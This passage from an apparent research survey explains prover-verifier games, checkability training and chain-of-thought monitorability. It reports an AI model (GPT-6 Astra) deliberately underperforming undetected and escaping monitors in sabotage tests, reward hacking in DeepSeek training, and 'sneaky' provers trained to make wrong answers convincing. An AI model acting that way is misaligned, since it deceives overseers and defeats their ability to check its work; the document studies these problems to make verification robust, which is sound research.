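They also cut traces short to see how much the answer depended on them. By the end of training, cutting the trace had little effect on the answers in 18 tasks, which suggests the model had effectively settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended very low, a version of the model trained to answer immediately did about as well or better.

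Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a geometry task, for instance, the trained model wrote out the slopes and equations of lines, then calculated where they met. But when the task was to rearrange a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The sufficiency test differs from human review. A trace with the step "multiply the three numbers in the question" would fail because GPT-4o mini isn't given those numbers in one of its two attempts, though a human reader could see them. But a trace with a mistake can pass if it leads GPT-4o mini to the same wrong answer both times. The results therefore show that many traces became less self-contained, but not that people would have made more errors judging them.

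Low sufficiency was also avoidable. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for both properties, reasoning became more informative and accuracy stayed the same. A small amount of training on good examples beforehand also helped. The problem therefore seems to come from what the reward omits rather than from a general conflict between accuracy and clear reasoning.

### Models whose reasoning remains readable

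The strongest evidence against a general decline in readability comes from Emmons and colleagues, whose AI grader gave five recent models near-perfect scores for legibility. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%, despite occasionally switching to Chinese. No trace from any of the five scored below 2 out of 4. The grader took off marks for repetitive or convoluted reasoning, never for strange codes.

These results make it implausible that modern reasoning models generally write gibberish. But they don't show that correctness-only training preserves readability, because DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained only for correctness. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1's initial training examples included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then added the language reward. A fairer test of correctness-only training would grade R1-Zero.

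The grader also doesn't account for some of the difficulties that Kirchner and colleagues' reviewers faced. It has no time limit, and it doesn't mark a trace down for being long or exploring wrong paths. It is given only traces that reached the right answer, so its scores can't show whether errors are easy to find. A trace could therefore get a perfect score even if a person couldn't check it in 45 seconds.

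Roytburg and colleagues asked Phi-3-Mini to find naturally occurring errors in mathematical traces. Phi-3-Mini's F1 score was only 0.47 on traces from GPT-OSS-120B, another of the models with a near-perfect score, compared with 0.63 on traces from the smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B. The wrong traces from the two models may not be equally difficult to judge, so this comparison is only suggestive.

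### Falling monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

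The Stack quotes Astra's system card, a technical report on the model, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The card also reports that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, so it is less likely that Astra's traces reveal less simply because they are shorter.

These results do not show that Astra's text is unreadable, because clear reasoning can also be hard to monitor if it leaves things out. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says its findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The findings concern Astra's private reasoning, so they are weak evidence of whether its final answers are harder to check.

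It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the reward. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that repeats some of the model's internal computation before it produces each piece of text. This could let a model do more work without writing it down, whatever its developers reward. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly that other companies might copy the design and take it further, not necessarily that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

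### Whether a separate answer solves the problem for users

Developers can train the final answer separately from the reasoning trace, so the answer can be clear even when the trace is obscure. DeepSeek did this for R1 on general requests, using a helpfulness reward model that judged only the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had compared.

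On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers to general requests, R1 had a win rate of 87.6%, against 70.0% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. The judge saw only R1's final summaries. This result gives good reason to doubt that Kirchner and colleagues' unintelligible solutions are typical of what users of current models read. Their experiment had no separate step in which the model could turn its working into a presentable answer.

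But the high win rate doesn't show that people could find the errors in R1's summaries, because a judge can prefer an answer without noticing that it is wrong. DeepSeek also saw reward hacking when it trained for too long on the helpfulness reward. Reward scores kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

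Tests by Roytburg and colleagues also suggest that such rewards would do little to help a weak checker. They used three existing reward models to score reasoning traces for 1,761 problems that all 12 of their reasoning models had solved, and found almost no relationship between a trace's reward and how well weaker models could use it. Reward models might be better at scoring finished answers than reasoning traces.

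## The prover-verifier game and what its theorems establish

If rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to check, a developer could also reward solutions that convince a checker. But the model may then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In these proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that follows a procedure people trust.

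Suppose a woman says that two teas taste different, but her brother can't taste any difference. He secretly tosses a coin to decide which tea to pour, then asks her which one it is. She will be right every time if the teas taste different to her, but if they are identical she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers would therefore give her brother good evidence that the teas differ, even though he can't taste the difference himself.

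The test is complete because a true claim always passes, and it is nearly sound because a false one rarely does. Formal definitions allow for small errors of both kinds. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines a proof system as valid if the verifier accepts every true claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ and accepts any false claim with probability at most $\epsilon_s$, whatever the prover does, where $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. In the test with ten cups of tea, $\epsilon_c$ is 0 and $\epsilon_s$ is 1/1,024.

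The brother's test works because he can ask questions and his sister can't predict the coin. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that randomness and interaction let a verifier check some claims for which nobody knows a short written proof.

The usual definition requires soundness even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also describes a weaker version, the interactive argument, which must be sound only against provers with realistic limits on computing power. Kirchner and colleagues take a loosely similar approach by requiring soundness against only one family of models.

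In the classical theory, people design the verifier and prove that it is sound. Nobody knows how to do that for most of what language models write, so researchers have tried to train a verifier by having it play against a prover.

### The game and its two losses

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up the game around yes-or-no questions. The prover receives a problem $x$ and sends one message $z$. The verifier then gives a probability $p_v$ to each answer. Both players are neural networks, and training adjusts each to reduce its own loss. The verifier's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the correct answer $y$:

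$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

The prover's loss is low when the verifier gives a high probability to "yes", whether or not that is correct:

$$\mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(\text{yes}\mid x,z)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and messages. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

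When the correct answer is "yes", the same verdict reduces both losses, so the prover has an incentive to help the verifier. When it is "no", the prover has an incentive to mislead the verifier. The game needs ground-truth labels because the verifier's loss depends on $y$, although the prover's loss doesn't.

Anil and colleagues want the game to produce a verifier that is both complete and sound.

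### Why the order of play matters

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on which strategies the players settle on. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right alone. Everyone driving on the right is also a Nash equilibrium, so a game can have several equilibria, and some may be worse than others.

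In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, called the leader, commits first, and the other responds in whatever way suits it best. The leader takes that response into account when choosing. For example, a shop is the leader when it sets a price, expecting customers to buy less if it is too high.

In the prover-verifier game, a player's strategy is its network weights, which determine how it handles every possible problem. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, varying which player commits first and when the problem becomes known. In the table, a protocol is labeled "good" if it is complete and sound.

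| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then problem | Yes | No | Coordination failure |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover withholds information |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
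| Problem first, then the players in any of three orders | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears when the problem is known before the verifier commits. Suppose the problem is whether 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, a verifier that always answers "no" has zero loss on this problem without reading the prover's message, but it would be wrong on any problem whose correct answer is "yes".

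If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. The verifier would use informative messages to reject false claims, and each confident rejection greatly increases the prover's loss. With uninformative messages, the verifier can only guess. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true.

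When both players choose their strategies simultaneously, they can get stuck in a coordination failure. Suppose the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends nonsense. Sending real proofs wouldn't help the prover because the verifier would ignore them, and reading the messages wouldn't help the verifier because they are nonsense. The players could reach a good protocol only if both changed their strategies.

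These failures disappear when the verifier commits to a rule for every problem before the prover responds. If the rule accepts a false claim, the prover can exploit that mistake, which increases the verifier's loss. The verifier therefore does best with a rule that has no such mistakes, if one is available. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the good protocols, but their proof assumes that the verifier can adopt a perfect rule.

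### A worked example with one bit

Anil and colleagues use a small game, the binary erasure channel, to show how training can reach a good protocol. The game is named after a communication line that sometimes loses a bit but never changes it. The problem is a single bit $x$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message and has to estimate the probability that $x$ is 1. The prover can send "0", "1" or a blank, but it cannot send "1" when $x$ is 0 or "0" when $x$ is 1. The message "1" is therefore proof that $x$ is 1. The prover's loss falls as the verifier's estimate rises, whatever $x$ is.

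Let $a$ be how often the prover sends "1" when $x$ is 1, and $b$ how often it sends "0" when $x$ is 0. Otherwise it sends a blank. The probability that $x$ is 1 after a blank is

$$\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

The researchers smooth the verifier's estimates to keep them away from 0 and 1. For example, if the estimate is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the true probability, it is 0.95 after "1" and 0.05 after "0".

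Training could go as follows:

1. At the start, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, so the verifier's estimate after a blank is 0.5.
2. When $x$ is 1, sending "1" produces an estimate of 0.95 instead of 0.5, so training makes the prover send it more often. When $x$ is 0, a blank produces 0.5 instead of 0.05, so the prover sends more blanks.
3. Suppose $a$ rises to 0.9 and $b$ falls to 0.1. Most blanks now come from cases where $x$ is 0, and the verifier's estimate after a blank drops to 0.14.
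4. The lower estimate gives the prover even more reason to send "1" whenever it can. Eventually $a$ reaches 1, and a blank produces the same low estimate as "0".

The verifier now gives a high probability only after seeing proof, and the prover always sends proof when it has any. Anil and colleagues show that training in small steps reaches this result if the verifier learns much faster than the prover and every permitted message has some chance of being sent at the start. If the prover only ever sent blanks, the verifier could not learn what "1" means, and the game could get stuck in a coordination failure.

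The result reverses if the prover commits first and takes the verifier's response into account. Sending "1" whenever possible and a blank otherwise gives the prover an average loss of about 2.2, because the verifier rejects the blanks. Sending only blanks keeps the verifier's estimate at 0.5 and gives the prover a loss of 1. Anil and colleagues prove that training in this version ends with the prover sending only blanks.

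Smoothing also fixes a small gap in the argument for letting the verifier commit first. Without smoothing, a perfect verifier gives false claims a probability of exactly 0, so the prover's average loss is infinite whether or not it sends good proofs of true claims, and it has no incentive to send them. In the smoothed example, once the verifier has committed to accepting only "1", the prover's loss is 2.2 if it sends proof whenever possible and about 4.3 if it sends only blanks.

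### Attacking a trained verifier

A verifier can score well during training without checking anything, because the prover's messages may differ accidentally between true and false claims and the verifier may learn to recognise the difference. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it and adjusted the messages directly to make the verifier as likely as possible to output "yes".

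They began with a version of the one-bit game that had 16 possible messages. The verifier trained in the game accepted every true claim and no false ones under either attack. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a cooperative prover, whose loss rewarded the correct answer. This verifier also accepted every true claim, but under attack it accepted every false one. Cooperative training can make an arbitrary message mean "1", and a hostile prover can then send that message when $x$ is 0.

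The other task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign that is either red or blue. The prover always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only a few small parts of the image, so it depends on the prover's message to know where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if it was blue. If it was red, the prover sent the location of whichever patch looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

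The frozen FindThePlus verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the adjusted messages. The cooperative verifier scored 0 in both tests. Anil and colleagues label this score precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) in their tables, but refer to specificity (the share of false claims that the verifier rejects) in the captions. The scores of 0 only make sense as specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of 0. A score of 0.99 then means that the verifier accepted about 1% of the false claims.

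The contrast between 0.99 and 0 shows that giving the prover an incentive to mislead can teach a verifier to check. But the FindThePlus figures come from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint that did best against the optimised messages, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the game can produce a robust verifier than that it reliably will. Both tasks also had an easy check, such as looking at the right patch of the image, and many harder problems may not have one.

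### The version for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues changed the game so that the verifier judges a proposed solution instead of answering the problem itself. One prover has two roles. In the helpful role it writes solutions $h(x)$ and should be right, and in the sneaky role it writes solutions $s(x)$ and should be wrong. The verifier gives each solution a convincingness score $v$. Its utility is higher when its scores match the correctness of both kinds of solution:

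$$R_V=-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\left[l\big(v(x,h(x)),\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,h(x))\big)\right]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\left[l\big(v(x,s(x)),\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,s(x))\big)\right]$$

The loss $l$ is zero only when the score is exactly right, meaning 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The prover's reward averages over its two roles:

$$R_P=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(v(x,h(x)),\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,h(x))\big)\right]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(v(x,s(x)),1-\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,s(x))\big)\right]$$

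The second input to $r$, called $q$, is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2$$

A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more. A simple reward that meets both conditions gives the verifier's score to a solution that fits and −2 to one that doesn't. If the sneaky prover wrongly claims that Shawna's father is 75 and the verifier scores the solution 0.6, the prover earns 0.6. If the prover gives the correct age of 45, it earns −2, however convincing the solution is.

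In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues consider a game in which the verifier commits first and each prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. They state that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form a Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

One direction of the proof starts with a prover-verifier pair that is complete and sound. The helpful prover has the highest possible reward, since all its solutions are correct and score 1. The sneaky prover can't get a score above 0 for any incorrect solution, and it would earn even less by writing a correct one. Since the verifier also makes no mistakes, no player can gain by changing strategy.

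The other direction assumes an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. Since the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover's solutions all score 1, which gives completeness. Soundness holds because if any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by using it, and the game would not be in equilibrium.

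The theorem doesn't guarantee clear writing, because a verifier that accepts the unreadable solution about Aliya's family can still satisfy it. Any pressure towards clarity has to come from the verifier's limitations, which the theorem doesn't model.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the sneaky prover can change its solution to one problem without changing its solutions to others. A neural network generally can't do this, because it uses the same weights for every problem.

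Suppose there are two problems and only two possible sneaky provers. Prover A writes wrong solutions to both problems, and the verifier gives each a 0. Prover B solves one problem correctly and writes a wrong solution to the other, which the verifier gives a 1. With the simple reward above, A averages 0 and B averages −0.5, so A is the better choice. The verifier makes no mistakes on A's solutions, and if the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and score 1, the game is in equilibrium. But the verifier isn't sound, because it would give B's wrong solution a 1.

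Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models cover only some of the possible mappings and choose outputs at random instead of following a fixed mapping. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the models they trained.

The assumption that the verifier reaches zero loss is even more restrictive. An unlimited verifier could reach zero loss by grading final answers perfectly, but the game is meant to help a verifier that can't grade them perfectly.

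A verifier may be too weak to tell the solution ending in 45 from the one ending in 75, so that it must give both the same score. If $l$ is the usual logarithmic loss, the best score is 0.5. The helpful prover keeps giving the correct solution, the sneaky prover keeps giving the wrong one, and none of the three can do better. This is an equilibrium, but the verifier is neither complete nor sound. An equilibrium shows only that the verifier is doing as well as it can against these provers, and it may still be doing poorly.

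Even a perfect equilibrium would be only as good as the labels. If the recorded answer for the father's age were mistakenly 75, a verifier could satisfy the theorem by rejecting every solution that ended in 45, the correct answer. Anil and colleagues needed labels only for the verifier's loss, but here the prover's reward also depends on them. Nobody can calculate that loss or reward for a research plan with no answer key.

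The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium, and there is no general guarantee that training neural networks will find one efficiently. Kirchner and colleagues alternate between training the verifier and the prover, aiming for an approximate equilibrium in which neither would benefit from a small change to itself. The reward that worked best in their experiments breaks the first of the theorem's two conditions, and a reward closer to the theory gave worse results.

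I think the theorem is mainly a reason to design the game so that the verifier commits first and the prover searches for its mistakes. It gives little reason to trust a particular trained verifier.

These limits matter even more if the verifier is a person. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, but human reviewers make mistakes.

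### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

Some of these difficulties disappear if people write the verifier themselves and prove that it is sound. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that give an answer and then prove to such a verifier that the answer is correct. On every problem, the verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a full description of how the verifier works.

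The guarantee for the model is weaker, because it only has to convince the verifier on most problems of the kind people will ask. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability at least $\beta$ and has a soundness error of $s$, the model is correct with probability at least $\beta-s$. For example, if the model convinces the verifier 95% of the time and the soundness error is 1%, the model is right at least 94% of the time. Users can also check each answer separately instead of relying on the model's average accuracy.

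Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train these models. One uses transcripts of exchanges that the verifier accepted, and the other uses reinforcement learning with the verifier's decision as the reward. Reinforcement learning needs no separate answer key here, because the verifier is unlikely to accept a wrong answer.

As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For example, a proof that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6 needs only two facts: 6 divides both numbers, and 3 × 18 − 48 = 6. The equation means that any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

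The approach applies only where a sound verifier is available. People can write one for common divisors because they can define a correct answer exactly and prove that the check works. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a program can learn a sound verifier from examples of correct proofs. In one result, the learner has a finite set of $|H|$ candidate verifiers and sees $m$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned verifier wrongly rejects correct proofs at a rate at most of order $(|H|+\log(1/\delta))/m$, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the bound. The learner still needs a trusted source of correct proofs.

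### Several rounds of questions

In the games studied by Anil and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues, the prover sends a single message and the verifier can't ask about it. A verifier that receives one message and must never accept a false claim can check only claims that have a short written proof. Hammond and Adam-Day study longer exchanges between neural networks. In theory, these let a verifier check a wider range of claims, including any whose truth a computer could determine with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

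Hammond and Adam-Day also argue that Anil and colleagues' main theorem fails if the verifier may sometimes accept a false claim. Their example shows that a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. It is also meant to show that an equilibrium need not be valid, but this part doesn't appear to work as printed, because the prover in the supposed equilibrium could do better by switching to another of its listed strategies. Their concern is still reasonable, because if 99% of claims are true, a verifier with an imperfect test may keep its average loss low by accepting almost everything, including the false claims.

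Their solution is to train on the worst cases instead of the average. The verifier's loss becomes its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false one. They prove that, with this loss and several rounds of messages, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. They note that such an equilibrium is hard to find, partly because a training set may not include the worst cases.

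Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on a simple problem, deciding whether two small graphs have the same structure. The verifier couldn't reliably do this alone. When it could exchange several messages with one prover, it learned to judge matching graphs almost perfectly. It could, for example, pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. Performance did not improve under the other protocols, including debate between two provers, but Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to how well the task suits questions to a single prover.

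In a harder test, language models had to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically introduced by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini was the verifier. The two best protocols, which both used several rounds of messages, improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

Some of that advantage may have come from how the researchers trained the lone verifier. The original method kept only examples that the verifier had judged correctly, which worsened its initial tendency to reject programs. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the correct labels, its accuracy rose considerably without a prover's help. The experiments also did not use the more advanced training methods that the theory calls for. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against taking their results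 as a guarantee of safety.

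## Training a model against a small verifier on grade-school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues turned the game into a training procedure for language models, which they call checkability training. Their prover and verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family, but the prover is much larger. OpenAI says it took about 1,000 times as much computation to develop as the verifier. In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then train the prover to write solutions that this verifier scores highly.

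A round is a stage of training, not an exchange of messages. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that the game is still Anil and colleagues' single-message version.

### How a round works

The problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 more, generated with ChatGPT and validated, so that training wouldn't be limited by a shortage of problems. They randomly split the whole set in half, using one half to train the prover and the other to train the verifier. Because the verifier never trains on the prover's problems, it can't use memorized answers to score the prover's solutions.

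Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions to its half of the problems, using the labels to mark each solution right or wrong. In round 0, all the solutions come from the starting prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these. Each prover contributes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover on the other half of the problems. For each problem they assign the prover a role at random, helpful or sneaky. Both roles use the same model, and only the instructions and the reward differ.
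3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. (In some experiments they used a fixed number of steps instead.)
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training mixture, return both models to their original weights, and begin the next round.

Only the mixture of solutions changes between rounds. Solutions that fooled the verifier in round 1 are in its training data for round 2, labelled as wrong, so the next sneaky prover has to find a different trick. According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier.

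Resetting the weights also makes the rounds easier to compare. The sneaky prover starts each round from the same model, so if it needs more training steps to fool the verifier in round 4 than in round 1, the verifier has probably improved.

### What the verifier learns

The verifier in the theory gives a score between 0 and 1. The one in the experiments gives a score $V(x,z)$ that can be any number, and it learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. If $z^+$ is a right solution and $z^-$ a wrong one, its loss is

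$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x,z)^2\right]$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. (Kirchner and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimising it would teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.)

Suppose the verifier gives a score of 1.2 to the solution that makes Shawna's father 45 and 0.2 to the one that makes him 75. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the first term is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the term would be about 1.31. Training therefore pushes the right solution's score above the wrong one's.

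The second term, weighted by a small constant $\lambda$, keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, adding 100 to every score for a problem would not change the loss.

This loss trains the verifier to rank solutions, but it doesn't set a minimum score for accepting one. Anyone using the verifier to accept or reject single solutions would have to choose that threshold separately. Kirchner and colleagues chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience, and in preliminary experiments a standard loss on single solutions produced much the same training behaviour.

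### Two ways to reward the prover

The prover writes several solutions to a problem in its assigned role, and the verifier scores each one. Subtracting the average of these scores gives solution $i$ a normalised score $V'_i$, which is positive if the solution is more convincing than average. Let $c_i$ be +1 if solution $i$ is correct and −1 if it isn't, and let $\rho$ be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. The main reward, signed relative convincingness, is

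$$R_{\text{SRC}}(z_i)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{when } V'_i\le 0\\ c_i\,\rho\,V'_i & \text{when } V'_i>0.\end{cases}$$

A solution that the verifier scores above average earns that score if it fits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, whether it is right or wrong.

The alternative, correctness-gated convincingness, puts correctness first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}}(z_i)=\begin{cases}V(x,z_i) & \text{if } c_i\,\rho=+1\\ -2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

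The table applies both rewards to four invented solutions. Their average score is zero, so normalising leaves the scores unchanged.

| Solution | Score | Correct? | Helpful, main reward | Helpful, correctness first | Sneaky, main reward | Sneaky, correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | No | −2.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | Yes | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | Yes | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
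| D | −2.5 | Yes | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Solution A gets −2 in the helpful role under both rewards, but only by coincidence. The main reward penalizes a wrong solution more heavily the more convincing it is, so if A's score were 3, the main reward would be −3 and the alternative would still be −2.

The theorem requires every solution that fits the role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. The main reward breaks this rule. In the helpful role, a wrong solution with a score of 0.3 would get −0.3, more than the −1 that C and D get for being right but unconvincing. The theorem also requires the more convincing of two solutions that fit the role to earn more. The main reward breaks this rule too, because C and D get the same reward.

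The alternative reward is closer to the theory, though it can also fail. D is correct but gets −2.5 in the helpful role, less than A, which is wrong. The penalty of −2 is meant to be lower than any verifier score, and Kirchner and colleagues found that it was in practice, so cases like D should be rare.

They kept the main reward, despite its departure from the theory, because it worked better. A likely reason is how each reward treats a sneaky prover early in training, when most of its wrong solutions are easy to detect. Suppose the prover can write either an obviously wrong solution that scores −0.5 or a correct one that scores 0.2. The main reward gives −1 for the wrong solution and −0.2 for the correct one, so the prover keeps writing convincingly and has time to find subtle errors. A reward that puts correctness first gives −0.5 for the wrong solution and −2 for the correct one, which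 pushes the prover to write wrong solutions immediately, even if the errors are obvious.

The experiments fit this explanation. With the alternative reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its solutions became convincing more slowly. The number of steps it needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5, although it should rise steadily if the verifier is becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings or more rounds might have helped. They didn't test these solutions on people.

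### When style gives the answer away

The training can also fail if the two roles develop different writing styles. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are right and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong. If one usually begins "We start by" and the other "First we need", the verifier can get a low loss from the opening words, without checking any arithmetic.

Kirchner and colleagues tested how easy the roles were to tell apart by training a very small model, called a discriminator, to identify which role had written a solution. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training and measured its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

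With the main reward, the discriminator's score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last round. With the correctness-first reward, the roles were easy to distinguish in every round.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once a very small model can tell the helpful and sneaky provers' solutions apart by surface features, those solutions no longer help the verifier become robust. This would explain why the correctness-first reward did worse, but the evidence comes from comparing two training schemes that also differ in other ways. In later rounds, the sneaky prover takes longer to stop giving correct answers, and until it does, its solutions are less likely to differ from the helpful prover's. This could be a simpler explanation for part of the fall to 0.5.

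### How the solutions and errors change

Within each round, both roles become steadily more convincing to the verifier, but the helpful prover's accuracy rises for most of the round and then falls towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues think accuracy may fall because the two roles share weights, so teaching the model to be wrong in one role damages its performance in the other.

The helpful prover becomes more accurate across rounds. Its weights are reset each time, so it can't be building on what it learned earlier. One possible explanation is better feedback from the verifier. Another is more training, since the sneaky prover takes more steps to succeed in later rounds, which makes those rounds longer for both provers. Kirchner and colleagues report no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds of fixed length, which makes it less likely that longer training explains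 all of the improvement.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one early problem, John takes three exams in three hours, spending 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second, and the task is to find how long the third took. The answer is 45 minutes. A sneaky solution from late in round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. The verifier gave this solution a high score even though all three calculations are wrong. By round 3, a solution that fooled the verifier could contain a single error in an otherwise correct calculation, like the one that needed 3.25 gallons of paint.

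To measure this change, the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. In wrong solutions, the worst portion still got a very low rating, while the average rating rose. The errors had therefore become more concentrated, with better reasoning around them.

### Attacks on the verifier

A verifier that resists the prover it was trained with may still be easy to fool in other ways, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack it. These provers didn't have to share weights with a helpful prover. The researchers used three rewards: the main reward, the correctness-first reward, and the verifier's score alone.

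For the first two, an attack succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored, on average, as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third, it succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%, which meant that optimizing for a high score had made its answers less accurate.

All three kinds of attack took more steps in later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier whose initial training used 1% as much computation as the prover's. A verifier trained with 0.1% as much remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

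These results are good evidence that training made the verifiers more robust, particularly because two of the rewards differed from the one used in training. But the number of steps measures how much work an attack takes, not how likely the verifier is to accept a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete, and none of them uses the verifier's internal workings.

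They also tested how well each verifier could choose among solutions by the helpful prover of the same round. For each problem they took $n$ solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was right. Choosing at random would succeed half the time. Increasing $n$ makes the test harder in one respect, because a single overrated wrong solution is enough to make the verifier fail.

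The verifiers did better at this in later rounds. Balancing the solutions means the improvement doesn't simply come from the prover being right more often. It could come from a better verifier, clearer solutions or both, since the researchers replaced both models in each round.

### How small the verifier can be

Training behaved similarly with verifiers from 0.001 to about 0.016 of the prover's compute. It failed with verifiers outside that range on both sides.

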